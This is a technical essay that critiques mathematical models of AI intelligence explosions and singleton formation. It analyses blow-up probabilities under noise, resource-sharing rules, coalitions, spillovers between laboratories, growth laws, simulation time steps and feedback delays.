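Blow-up happens if the right-hand side reaches zero. Let J be the integral of G^b over all future time. The agent blows up exactly when b · r · J is greater than S₀^(−b).

J is random, but its distribution is known. A result called Dufresne's identity says that an integral of this form is distributed as a constant divided by a gamma variable, a positive random number from a standard family. *Beta-gamma algebra identities and Lie-theoretic exponential functionals of Brownian motion* (2014) gives a short proof and shows how to rescale the identity to other noise levels. Hariya (2018), in *On some identities in law involving exponential functionals of Brownian motion*, derives it by a different method. Here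 the rescaling gives

J = 2 / (b² · σ² · γ)

where γ is a gamma variable with shape parameter 1/b. Substituting this into the blow-up condition and rearranging, the agent blows up when γ is less than 2rS₀^b/(bσ²). So

probability of blow-up = P(1/b, 2rS₀^b / (bσ²))

P(a, x) is the regularised lower incomplete gamma function, the probability that a gamma variable with shape a falls below x. Most scientific software includes it; in Python's SciPy library it is called gammainc.

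The sign of the exponent on S₀ is easy to get wrong, because the blow-up condition contains S₀^(−b) and the final formula contains S₀^b. Only a positive sign makes sense in the final formula, since a negative one would make agents that start out more capable less likely to explode. The formula also has sensible limits, with the probability tending to 1 as the noise vanishes and to 0 as the noise grows without limit.

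A shorter derivation, using the standard "scale function", confirms the result. *Rivers under Noise* (2024) sets out this function for processes with constant noise, where it gives the chance of leaving an interval at the top before the bottom. The method applies here because the noise in ln S is constant. One change of variable turns the function's integral into the incomplete gamma function. For capped trials, the scale function also gives the chance of ever reaching a cap M, which is the blow-up probability from the starting point divided by the blow-up probability from M.

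### What the cap adds

With an agent that starts at S = 3 and holds half the pool, the formulas give these values:

| b | σ | Break-even capability | Blow-up from 3 | Reaches 10^8 from 3 | Blow-up from 10^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.00006 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 | nearly 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 102 | 0.07 | 0.07 | nearly 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | about 10^35 | 10^−12 | 0.00013 | 8 × 10^−9 |

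For b = 0.3, the exponent in Langley's main runs, the cap causes almost no error in identifying which agents blow up. Even at σ = 2, where only 7% of agents blow up, an agent at 10^8 is so far above the break-even capability that it has a negligible chance of falling back.

In the last row, self-improvement is barely faster than exponential and the noise is heavy. An agent at 10^8 is still far below the break-even capability, so scoring it as an explosion would almost always be wrong. But only about one run in 8,000 reaches 10^8, so a batch of 300 trials would probably contain no such error. If the agent has captured the whole resource pool by the time it reaches 10^8, r is 1 instead of 0.5, the break-even capability drops to about 130,000, and the blow-up probability from the cap rises to 0.76.

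The cap causes the most errors when the exponent is exactly 1. With σ = 0.23 and half the pool, an agent starting at 3 typically reaches the cap of 10^8 after about 37 time units. Every run eventually reaches it, but none blows up in finite time, because growth is only exponential. A program that treated reaching the cap as proof of an explosion would be wrong every time. It would make the same mistake with the law dS/dt = S · ln S, even without noise.

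If b is constant and above zero, a modeller can therefore check a cap by comparing it with the break-even capability. A cap far above that level is safe for detecting blow-up. This check cannot be relied on if the growth law may change above the cap, as it would near a research frontier, because the formula assumes that the exponent is the same at every capability level.

### Why the trials had no failures

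The formula makes one of Langley's results puzzling. At σ = 1, it gives an agent at S = 3 with half the pool a 21% chance of never exploding. If two such agents were independent, neither would explode in about 4% of runs, or 13 out of 300, but Langley reports no such runs.

The shared pool explains part of the difference. When one agent falls behind, the other gets its resources. The survivor then has the whole pool, which raises its chance of exploding to about 99%.

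The threshold T also matters, because the formula assumes that the exponent stays above 1 however far an agent falls, whereas in Langley's model it drops below 1 under T. Below T, a less capable agent grows faster in percentage terms for a given share of resources, so an agent that falls is pushed back up and gets another attempt. With two agents, the one ahead always holds at least half the pool, so one of them always benefits from this push. Given unlimited time, one of them will explode at any noise level.

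The withdrawn claim therefore holds in the long run for that version of the model, but only if a laboratory that has lost nearly all its capability can recover faster, in percentage terms, than it grew before, and can try again indefinitely. This is questionable, because a real laboratory would more likely close. If a modeller chose the exponent below T to describe ordinary diminishing returns, and it also guarantees that no failure is permanent, the guarantee is an artefact in the sense of Galán and colleagues.

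The way a program applies noise can have the same effect. The equation above makes shocks neutral on average for S, which creates the drag of σ²/2 on ln S. A program that adds symmetric shocks to ln S instead has no drag. Its growth term is always positive and its noise is constant, and *Finite Time Explosion of Stochastic Differential Equations* reports that for constant noise, the Osgood condition on the growth term determines whether blow-up occurs. Blow-up is therefore certain for any b above zero. The two programs differ by a single term, and readers can't tell which one produced a paper's results if the paper specifies only "multiplicative noise".

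### When Langley's warning matters

In the main runs, which use an exponent of 1.3, Langley's warning matters little for judging whether an agent that reached 10^8 would have exploded. It matters much more for judging whether that agent was a singleton, because the program stops as soon as one agent reaches 10^8.

Stopping the trial can conceal large differences in how long the follower would take to catch up. If the noiseless example with T = 3 continues past the stop, with the leader staying at 10^8 and the follower growing from 5.17, the follower catches up in about four time units when each agent has its own half of the resources. When they share the pool with α = 1, it needs about nine million time units because its share is so small.

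## How shared resources, spillovers, entrants and coalitions decide the outcome

The sharing rule that caused the delay of nine million time units can also produce a runaway leader in a race where no competitor's capability reaches infinity in finite time.

### A widening lead without a blow-up

Below Langley's threshold T, β is positive, so self-improvement alone gives slower than exponential growth. Dividing the growth law by S_i gives each agent's percentage growth rate:

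(dS_i/dt) / S_i = S_i^(α − β) / (S_1^α + … + S_N^α)

The denominator is the same for every agent, so only the exponent α − β determines which agent grows faster in percentage terms. If the coupling exponent α is larger than β, the more capable agent grows faster and its lead widens. If α is smaller than β, the lead shrinks, and if they are equal, the ratio of the agents' capabilities stays constant.

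A change of time variable from evolutionary theory makes the result easier to see. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, study molecules that copy themselves according to the law dx/dt = k · x^q. When the total population is held constant, the molecules compete, but each behaves as if it were growing freely when time is measured by a different variable, which they call internal time. Langley's shared denominator can be absorbed into an internal time in the same way. In internal time the agents do not interact, and each has a growth exponent of 1 − β + α, which is above 1 exactly when α exceeds β. Biologists call the outcome "survival of the common" when the exponent is above 1, because a type that starts out more numerous tends to win, and "survival of everybody" when it is below 1.

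On the ordinary clock, no agent's capability can become infinite in finite time. Multiplying each agent's growth law by S^(β−1) leaves that agent's share of the pool on the right-hand side, and the shares add up to 1. The sum of all the agents' S^β therefore rises by exactly β per time unit, whatever the value of α.

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and starting values of 1.1 and 1.0, the exponent on the internal clock is 1.5, so the two values of 1/√S stay 0.0465 apart, as they did for the agents that grew separately with q = 1.5. The follower levels off near 462, while the leader keeps growing, eventually as the square of time. The leader is ten times as large as the follower at about t = 118 and a hundred times as large at about t = 421. A modeller who counts a tenfold lead as a singleton would therefore report a singleton, even though each agent has diminishing returns throughout.

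The result is sensitive to α. With β still at 0.5:

| α | Ratio when the leader reaches 10,000 | Follower's eventual capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.01 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | no limit |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | about 3.3 million |
| 1 | 32 | about 462 |

Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect α to be above zero. A singleton below the threshold requires α to be greater than β, which is a stronger condition, and the argument gives no value for α or β.

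*Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* studies the same condition in a different setting. Balls arrive one at a time, and each lands in a bin with a probability proportional to the number of balls already there, raised to a power p. If p is above 1, one bin eventually receives every new ball. If p is between ½ and 1, one bin leads permanently from some point on, but the others keep receiving balls. If p is below ½, no bin ever leads permanently. Langley's rule has this form if S^β stands for the number of balls, with p = α/β, so monopoly again requires α to exceed β. In the middle case, a permanent leader need not be far ahead, so winner tests based on rank can mislead.

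Randomness also makes the follower's final level uncertain. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) shows that when p is above 1 and there are already many balls, a bin with more than half will very probably keep about that share or more. The number of balls in the losing bin has a power-law tail, so very large values are much more common than under a bell curve. If resources arrived in random lumps, 462 would be one value from a wide distribution.

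So far both agents have had the same growth law. If the follower in the α = 1 example improves faster by a constant factor, it wins once that factor exceeds √1.1, or about 4.9% faster. When α is below β, the final ratio between the agents depends on their growth laws and not on their starting values. Karev and Koonin's formula, applied to Langley's rule, puts an agent that improves 10% faster ahead by a final factor of 1.1^(1/(β − α)). This lead is finite but can become large as α approaches β, rising from 1.46 at α = 0.25 to 6.7 at α = 0.45.

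### A ceiling under a shared pool

When agents share a pool, the follower's growth depends on the leader's capability. The follower's lag therefore depends on the maximum capability, unlike when agents don't interact. Suppose the α = 1 example has a hard saturating ceiling of 10,000. The leader reaches it after about 231 time units, when the follower is at 313. The leader then stops growing but still claims 97% of the pool, and the follower takes another 1,095 time units to catch up.

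| Ceiling | Leader arrives | Lag if the leader keeps its share | Lag if the leader releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 231 | 1,095 | 165 |
| 100 million | 20,039 | 9.3 million | 19,957 |

For high ceilings, the lag in the third column is about 0.093 times the ceiling. The choice of ceiling therefore still determines the result when a modeller measures the lead in time to avoid the distortions of the ratio.

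In the last column, an agent that can no longer improve gives up its resources. With a ceiling of 10,000, this removes 930 of the 1,095 time units of lag. If resources are useful for almost any goal, as Omohundro argued, it is better to assume that the agent keeps them, but the modeller has to justify that assumption. If the leader keeps its share only because the modeller left the sharing formula unchanged when adding the ceiling, most of the lag is an artefact of the formula.

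A cap on returns can also make a test for dominance meaningless when countries share a market. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) simulates five countries and caps each country's return at one billion. A country counts as dominant when it reaches the cap, which the paper defines as capturing almost all of the market's returns. The United States dominated in all ten runs, China in nine and Germany in seven. In the second run, all three dominated, each with about 26% of total returns.

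### Separate pools

In ecology, species can escape competitive exclusion by living on different resources. Langley tested whether this would also prevent a singleton, by varying how far the resource pools of competing agents overlapped. *Godlike Causal Eventuality* gives the mean ratio between the agents at t = 15:

| Overlap | Mean ratio |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 265,477 |
| 0.50 | 85,290 |
| 0.20 | 15,357 |
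| 0.10 | 3,612 |
| 0.00 | 1,103 |

Since the ratio was still 1,103 with no overlap at all, Langley concluded that separate niches slow a singleton down without preventing it.

But agents with separate resource pools do not interact, so the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed lag. If each agent in the earlier example, with T = 3 and an exponent of 1.3 above T, has its own half of the resources, agents that start at 1.1 and 1.0 reach infinite capability at t = 6.80 and t = 6.99. The exact equations therefore give no capability ratio at t = 15, and a program can report one only if something has interrupted the growth.

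A cap of 10^8, which Langley used in the noise trials, would give almost the same figure. When the leader reaches it, the follower is at about 90,600, a ratio of 1,104. The match may be partly luck. The ratio at full overlap is far below the 19 million in Langley's earlier comparison of two agents, so the two runs can't have used the same settings. Still, with these two agents, a cap of one million would give a ratio of 31 and a cap of 10^12 would give 7.4 million, while the lag stays at 0.19 time units.

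With a saturating ceiling, then, agents in separate niches would be level again 0.19 time units after the leader arrived. With a shared pool and α = 1, the follower might need millions of time units to catch up. Separate niches therefore matter far more than the table suggests, where the ratio at full overlap is only about 240 times the ratio at no overlap.

*Godlike Causal Eventuality* presents the finding as a revision of earlier work, including Bostrom's 2005 note. Bostrom does not discuss separate resource niches there, but he does say that singletons could coexist if they were too far apart to have causal contact. He also suggests that wider use of cryptography might make some kinds of singleton harder to form.

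Langley also proposes a new condition for several agents to coexist stably, that one of them must never be able to reach a negative β. This seems backwards, because if one agent can blow up and the other cannot, their separation is permanent, which is the clearest singleton the model allows. Coexistence follows if neither agent can blow up and α is below β, or if both reach the same ceiling.

### Late entrants

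Langley measured how capable a late entrant would have to be to displace an agent that already leads, as a multiple of that incumbent's original capability. The entrant needed 3 times that capability at the moment the incumbent crossed the threshold, 19 times after 1.1 time units, 2,356 times after 2.1, and over a million times after 3.2. *Godlike Causal Eventuality* calls this barrier a moat.

The moat is little more than the incumbent's own growth curve, because all agents follow the same law and a newcomer wins if it arrives with more capability than the incumbent has at that moment. With the whole pool and an exponent of 1.3, an agent's capability grows from S = 3 to 23 after 1.1 time units and about 3,150 after 2.1, and becomes infinite after 2.4. Langley's figures are somewhat lower, as expected if the exponent rises smoothly to 1.3. The moat becomes infinite only because the incumbent's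 capability does, and if capability had a saturating ceiling, the moat could never exceed it.

In a second experiment, new agents kept arriving at random. Their capabilities followed a Pareto distribution, in which most entrants are weak and a few are very strong.

| Average arrivals per time unit | Incumbent survived |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 88% |
| 1.00 | 48% |
| 6.31 | 0% |

Survival seems to decline gradually as the entry rate rises, although Langley describes a critical rate of about 0.25, where survival has fallen below 90%. If every arrival had the same independent chance of displacing the incumbent, survival would fall exponentially with the entry rate. Fitting that curve to the 48% figure gives survival of 99% at the lowest rate, 83% at 0.25 and 1% at the highest. These values are close to Langley's, even though the curve has no critical point.

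Two assumptions limit what the survival rates can show. The first is the shape of the Pareto distribution. If its minimum is 1, an entrant has a one in nine chance of arriving above S = 3 when the tail exponent is 2, and a one in three chance when the exponent is 1. The second is Langley's choice to count whether the incumbent survived. A newcomer that displaces the incumbent may itself become the singleton, so a 0% survival rate is compatible with a singleton in every run. Frequent entry makes the winner less predictable, much as noise did.

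### Coalitions that cannot back one member

Weaker agents might try to stop a leader by pooling their resources. Langley set an eight-member coalition against a lone agent slightly more capable than any one member. The coalition received 88% of all resources and split them among its members, giving each about 11%. The lone agent received the other 12% and crossed the threshold first. Langley concluded that pooling is self-defeating.

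These percentages are what Langley's sharing rule gives when α is 1, each member is at 1.0 and the lone agent is at 1.1. The rule would give everyone exactly the same shares with no coalition, because at α = 1 the share of a group equals the sum of its members' separate shares. Treating the coalition as one agent with a capability of 8 has an effect only at other values of α:

| α | Lone agent's share, no coalition | Lone agent's share, against the coalition | Each member's share in the coalition |
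|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.6% | 27.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 11.0% |
| 1.5 | 12.6% | 4.9% | 11.9% |

When α is below 1, forming the coalition helps the lone agent it is meant to stop. Above about 1.05, each member receives more than the lone agent. Whether cooperation fails in this experiment therefore depends on setting α to a value at which pooling has no effect.

The same explanation may apply to another of Langley's results. Langley ran 50 trials each with no cooperation, ideal cooperation against whichever agent was ahead, and cooperation that members could leave when it suited them. Every trial produced a singleton, and all three conditions had the same mean time to a tenfold lead, 10.09. *Godlike Causal Eventuality* attributes this to rivalry inside the coalition, where suppressing one leader lets the next member rise. That process should change the timing at least a little,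 so the identical times are easier to explain if pooling left every agent's share unchanged.

Langley's coalition also fails because it has to spread its resources, as Langley concedes. The eight members could instead give all their resources to one member. With α = 1 and an exponent of 1 below the threshold, that member would overtake the lone agent after about 0.13 time units and reach S = 3 after about 1.2, when the lone agent is at S = 1.27. If the coalition divides its resources equally, the lone agent reaches S = 3 first, after about 7.9 time units. Real coalitions can concentrate their resources, for example by funding a joint laboratory.

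Langley accepts that a full merger would work, but counts the merged agent as another candidate singleton. Bostrom's definition allows this, since it also covers a democratic world republic. A simulation that reports only whether a singleton formed would give the same result for a cooperative world order as for the victory of the agent that order was meant to restrain.

### Copying from the leader

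In Langley's model a leader's growth can only hurt the others, because it takes resources from them, but in Gan's model it helps the follower, which copies the leader's discoveries. The follower's speed is its own research plus a fraction δ of the gap between the two countries. In the main calibration δ is 10.6% per month.

If the leader moves at a constant speed ν and the follower's own research at a constant speed a, the gap settles at

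G* = (ν − a) / δ

For example, if ν is 0.05 per month, a is 0.01 and δ is 0.1, the gap settles at 0.4 on Gan's capability index, whether it started at 0.1 or 0.8. The index ends at 1, so a race may finish before the gap has settled. Copying alone never puts the follower in front, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. The follower overtakes only if its own research advances faster than the leader does. In the calibration, a leader that uses 0.5% of its computing power for capability research loses its lead after about 20 months.

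Even very slow copying would reverse the result for α = 1 and β = 0.5, so a modeller who left out spillovers because they are small would get the wrong outcome. Suppose the follower also closes 1% of the gap per time unit. The leader cannot grow faster than √S, so the gap cannot be much more than 100 · √S. When the leader reaches 100 million, the follower is therefore within about 1% of it. Without copying, the follower would be at 460.

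Faster growth weakens this effect. If the leader grows exponentially at a rate g, its capability settles at 1 + g/δ times that of a follower that only copies. This ratio is about 1.5 for growth of 5% per month and Gan's value of δ. If the leader's capability instead becomes infinite at a finite date, with an exponent of 1.5, the ratio still goes to infinity, but the follower's capability becomes infinite on the same date, so its lag in time is zero.

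### Improvements that circulate between laboratories

Gan's discoveries flow from the leader to the follower. Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* lets them flow in every direction, so that a laboratory may get back an improved version of its own advance. For each pair of laboratories the model defines

K_ij = g_ij / σ_i

Here g_ij is how strongly an improvement at laboratory j raises research productivity at laboratory i, and σ_i is how quickly progress gets harder for laboratory i. The diagonal entries K_ii of the reproduction matrix K describe each laboratory's feedback on itself.

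Whether small improvements grow or fade depends on the spectral radius of K, ρ(K), which is its largest eigenvalue. If transfers take no time, improvements fade when ρ(K) is below 1 and amplify one another when it is above 1. They can amplify one another even if every laboratory's internal value is below 1. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal value of 0.7, with a transfer of 0.4 in each direction. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it were alone, but the matrix has eigenvalues of 1.1 and 0.3, so the gains grow when the two are linked.

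The second eigenvalue matters for singletons because it governs the difference between the two laboratories. An improvement that both have equally is multiplied by 1.1 at each step and grows, while a difference between them is multiplied by 0.3 and shrinks, so the competitors become more alike during takeoff. When transfer is weak, they can instead grow apart. With internal values of 1.0 and 0.6 and transfers of only 0.05, the spectral radius is about 1.006, and in the pattern that grows, the stronger laboratory gains about eight times as much as the weaker one.

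Burtsev compares three research environments. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means getting 50% of the way to the frontier of the current research paradigm, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means getting 80% of the way. Effort is relative to a reference level, and the delay is the time an improvement takes to feed back into research.

| Environment | Effort | Delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
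|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 16.53 | 6.13 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 12.58 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 13.42 | 4.45 |

Among the closed laboratories, the leader has an internal value of exactly 1.00, the others have values below 1, and the laboratories exchange little. In the open ecosystem, all three actors have internal values below 1 but exchange a lot. Under global competition, each bloc has an internal value below 1, and uneven transfers raise the spectral radius to about 1.15.

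The open ecosystem reaches both milestones before the closed laboratories, even though its lower effort and longer delay should slow it down, so its lead must come from the matrix. The comparison with global competition is harder to interpret because the matrix, the effort and the delay all change at once. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate the mechanisms and does not offer the dates as forecasts.

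The times are for the first actor to reach each milestone, so they don't measure the second actor's lag. Burtsev does report that the closed laboratories diverge as differences in their internal feedback accumulate. A modeller would also need the second actor's arrival times to test for a singleton.

### What a single capability number leaves out

All these rules for sharing, copying and entry depend on who is ahead. A single number S always provides a ranking, but real laboratories may lead on different things. Burtsev defines capability as the average fall, on a logarithmic scale, in the cost of performing a fixed set of tasks, and describes it as a local measure of research capability, not of intelligence in general. Suppose one laboratory has made coding 100 times cheaper and experimental design twice as cheap, while another has made both ten times cheaper. The first laboratory is ahead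 if the two tasks have equal weight, but the second is ahead if experimental design has 70% of the weight.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also objects that using one number implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research an AI system does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

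Tadepalli's formula for research output can show how this affects a race. Suppose two laboratories have one unit of human researchers each. Laboratory A's AI can do half of all research tasks, and its computers supply the equivalent of 100 units of researchers. Laboratory B's AI can do 90% of the tasks, but its computers supply only 10 units. With Tadepalli's estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, their research output is:

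| Computing power available to both | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| As described | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| Ten times | 5.8 | 68 |

A leads when computing power is scarce and B leads when it is plentiful, so no fixed values of S can rank the two laboratories correctly in all three rows. This is a particular problem for a rule that divides resources according to S, because the modeller has to decide who is ahead before sharing out the computing power, yet the amount of computing power affects who is ahead. If α is high, the rule then magnifies the modeller's choice.

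Whether there is an explosion also depends on the slower of the two kinds of progress, capability and efficiency. Tadepalli measures each by its return, the number of times it doubles when cumulative research doubles. An explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration, requires both returns to be above 1. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both 95% intervals extend below 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of simulated draws. A modeller who fitted a single growth exponent to the faster-moving measure could predict an explosion that the slower one rules out.

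In Langley's model, S determines both how fast an agent improves and how much of the world's resources it obtains. These abilities may not go together. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones because AI systems might get better at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting better at other economically valuable work. A laboratory with such systems could have a high growth exponent and still gain few customers or chips from its progress. The coupling exponent for its research capability would then be close to zero, and the resource feedback that widens the lead in Langley's model would have little effect.

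## How the growth law and the time step create or remove an explosion

A simulated agent's capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the growth law is steep enough and the self-improvement loop can run infinitely many times before that date. Modellers often determine whether these conditions hold unintentionally, when they choose a power of S for the growth law and a differential equation for the dynamics. Langley's theorem depends on both choices, because it derives the infinite lead from the leader's blow-up.

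### Faster than exponential without a blow-up

For a growth law dS/dt = f(S) where f(S) stays positive, Ord's condition for a blow-up, known as the Osgood condition, is that the integral of 1/f(S) up to infinity is finite.

Growth faster than exponential requires less than this. It only requires the percentage growth rate, f(S)/S, eventually to exceed every fixed value. The law dS/dt = S · ln S, which fails the Osgood condition, does that, since its percentage growth rate is ln S. Its integral, ln(ln S), rises extremely slowly but has no limit, and the solution is a double exponential:

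S(t) = S₀^(e^t)

An agent whose capability starts at 3 reaches about 20 at t = 1, 3,350 at t = 2 and 3.8 billion at t = 3, and its capability stays finite at all later times. With one more factor of ln S in the growth law, its capability would become infinite at t = 0.91.

The usual power law, dS/dt = k · S^q, cannot represent growth that is faster than exponential but never blows up. Growth is faster than exponential only when q is above 1, and every q above 1 produces a blow-up in finite time. A modeller who fits this law to faster-than-exponential growth will therefore always get a blow-up date.

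Suppose capability S truly grows at the rate S · ln S, and a modeller fits a power law that matches this rate and its slope at the current S. The fitted exponent is 1 + 1/ln S. If S is 3 at t = 0, the exponent is 1.91 and the fitted law predicts a blow-up at t = 1. At t = 1, S has reached about 20, and a new fit predicts a blow-up at t = 2. A fit made at any capability level predicts a blow-up exactly one time unit later.

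Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up. If monthly growth climbed from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points each month, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, although the early measurements might look like the start of a blow-up.

S · ln S lies between an exponent of exactly 1 and any exponent above 1, so one might object that it is too special a case to matter. Ord answers that this objection already assumes a power law. The form could arise if S counted AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred it to a power law because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord grants that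 duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily move growth out of this narrow range.

The growth law also affects whether a capped simulation finds a singleton. Take two agents that do not interact and start at 3.3 and 3.0. Under dS/dt = S^1.5, the leader is ten times ahead when it reaches about 6,500. Under dS/dt = S · ln S, it is not ten times ahead until it reaches 3.4 trillion. With Langley's cap of 10^8, a program that counts a tenfold lead as a singleton would report one under S^1.5 but only a 4.4-fold lead under S · ln S.

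### What a fixed time step does to a race

A simple program replaces the differential equation with a difference equation, in which each step adds a finite amount to S:

S(n+1) = S(n) + h · f(S(n))

Here h is the length of the time step. In such a program, no growth law can make capability infinite in finite time. Ord shows that the explosive law f(S) = S² instead makes capability grow as a double exponential, while f(S) = e^S, also explosive, makes it grow as a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller at each step.

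The change can alter the result of a race. Take q = 1.5 and k = 0.1 per month again, with a leader at 1 and a rival at 0.9:

| | Exact solution | One-month steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leader at month 20 | infinite | 53 |
| Rival at month 20 | 342 | 31 |
| Lead reaches tenfold | month 19.5 | month 26 |
| Leader's capability then | 1,600 | 51,000 |

If each run stops when the leader reaches a cap of 10,000, the leader in the exact solution finishes at 41 times its rival's level. In the monthly program, the leader is at 5,900 in month 25 and would jump to 51,000 in month 26. If the program clips that value to 10,000 before scoring the run, the rival is at 4,500 and the leader is only 2.2 times as high. That ratio was never above 5.6 in any earlier month, so if a singleton is defined by a tenfold lead, the exact solution produces one and the monthly program does not.

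The right answer depends on what the month represents. If the modeller meant the continuous equation and chose one-month steps for convenience, the missing singleton is an artefact, and rerunning the model with smaller steps would show this. But if a laboratory needs a month to turn an improvement into better research, the monthly program is the more faithful model. The blow-up in the exact solution is then the artefact, because the differential equation assumes that each improvement speeds up research instantly.

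Some solvers shorten their steps as the curve gets steeper, which can restore the blow-up. Suppose the program sets each step so that S rises by exactly 10%. With the same growth law, the first step lasts a month and each later one is about 4.7% shorter than the last. Infinitely many such steps fit into 21.5 months, so the simulation approaches a blow-up at that time, six weeks later than in the exact solution. A solver's step-size setting can determine whether the simulated loop has a minimum duration.

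### Generation time

Ord makes the duration of the loop an explicit part of the model. The generation time, Tₙ, is the time that the nth round of self-improvement takes, and the gain, ΔSₙ, is how much capability that round adds. Both can change from one round to the next. Capability then blows up at a finite date if and only if

- the sum of all the generation times is finite, and
- the sum of all the gains is infinite.

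If generation times shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and larger gains can't make capability infinite by then. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many rounds.

Ord gives one example of a loop that does not explode and one of a loop that does. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n time units and multiplies S by 2^S. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 time units, which is very slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to S. The sum of 1/n is infinite and the sum of 1/n^1.01 is finite, so only the second loop completes infinitely many rounds in a finite time, and S grows without limit in that time.

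This classification seems an odd guide to which agent is winning. If both agents start at 1, then after four rounds, at about t = 2.1, the agent that never blows up has a capability of more than 10^619, while the agent that does blow up is at about 3. The latter blows up at about t = 100.6, and halfway to that time it has reached only about 70. A modeller who defined a singleton by an infinite lead would still name it the winner.

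Generation time differs from doubling time, which also depends on how much each round adds. If every round takes a month but the gains keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while capability stays finite at every date. A shrinking doubling time therefore means that growth is faster than exponential, but not that capability will become infinite in finite time.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could approach zero. Some loops might take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software that organises its own work, but Ord expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Designing better pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. Automation might shorten these times by a large factor and still leave a minimum for each.

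With such a minimum, Ord expects growth to start as an exponential driven by human researchers, speed up while automation shortens the loop, and settle into a much faster exponential once the loop can get no shorter. Growth would level off later, as capability nears its limit. Faster-than-exponential growth without a blow-up is then the normal outcome, whereas among differential equations it is a narrow special case.

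The minimum generation time also determines how far apart the agents are during the fast exponential phase. Suppose each round raises capability by 50%, and a follower repeats the leader's path four weeks later:

| Duration of a round | Leader's lead over the follower |
|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 1.5 for four weeks after each improvement, otherwise none |
| 4 weeks | 1.5 |
| 1 week | 5.1 |
| 1 day | about 85,000 |

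If a singleton is defined as a tenfold lead, only the last row produces one, although the lag is four weeks in every row. The modeller therefore needs evidence of how long a round lasts, a quantity that a continuous equation does not contain. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

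### Limits on power and limits on speed

Physical limits can exclude a blow-up even in a continuous model, given a further assumption about the effect of capability on improvement. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* uses limits on electrical power, memory and bandwidth to derive an upper bound on the rate of improvement. The bound is the product of two factors, one that depends on capability and one for how fast the hardware can process information. The paper proves that capability cannot blow up if the hardware factor stays finite and the capability factor alone would not cause a blow-up.

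That proviso matters because, if the capability factor is S^1.5, a cap on power only changes the constant k. Halving k in the example above delays the blow-up from month 20 to month 40. Capability can still become infinite on a fixed supply of power because, in the model, each unit of computation produces ever more improvement. A minimum generation time, by contrast, rules out the blow-up for every growth law.

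The paper begins with separate update cycles, then derives its differential equation by letting the time between updates go to zero while the improvement in each update shrinks in proportion. In Ord's analysis, this step makes a blow-up possible for steep growth laws. The conditions for a blow-up in the continuous equation therefore do not carry over to a laboratory whose update cycle has a minimum length.

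The paper also proposes estimating the local growth exponent from data and treating a value that stays above 1, while resource limits are not yet binding, as evidence for a blow-up. The law S · ln S has a local exponent above 1 at every capability level, yet it does not blow up in finite time. The paper's own test, the Osgood integral, classifies this law correctly, but applying the test requires knowing f far beyond the range of the data.

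### A delay in the feedback

A modeller can keep a continuous equation and still give the loop a duration. In a delay equation, today's growth depends on capability some time ago:

dS/dt = f(S(t − T))

With a fixed delay T, capability in this equation cannot become infinite in finite time. Its growth over the next T time units depends only on its past values, which are all finite, so it stays finite over that interval. The same reasoning applies to each later interval of length T.

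*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses a delay of this kind to find out how fast an improvement can amplify itself. For a single laboratory, the reproduction matrix K is just one number, R, and small improvements amplify when it is above 1. Their growth rate λ satisfies

λ + vσ = vσ · R · e^(−λτ)

where v is the current speed of progress, σ is how quickly research gets harder, and τ is the time an improvement takes to feed back into research. Dividing by vσ shows what happens when research throughput is very high. The term λ/(vσ) disappears, leaving R · e^(−λτ) = 1, so λ approaches (ln R)/τ.

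Take R = 1.5 and the paper's reference delay of half a year:

| Throughput vσ, per year | λ with no delay | λ with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.80 |
| no limit | no limit | 0.81 |

Increasing throughput a hundredfold makes improvements amplify a hundred times as fast if there is no delay, but only 2.7 times as fast with the delay. The laboratory cannot multiply an improvement by more than 1.5 per half-year, however much computing power it has, so only a shorter delay or a higher R would raise that limit.

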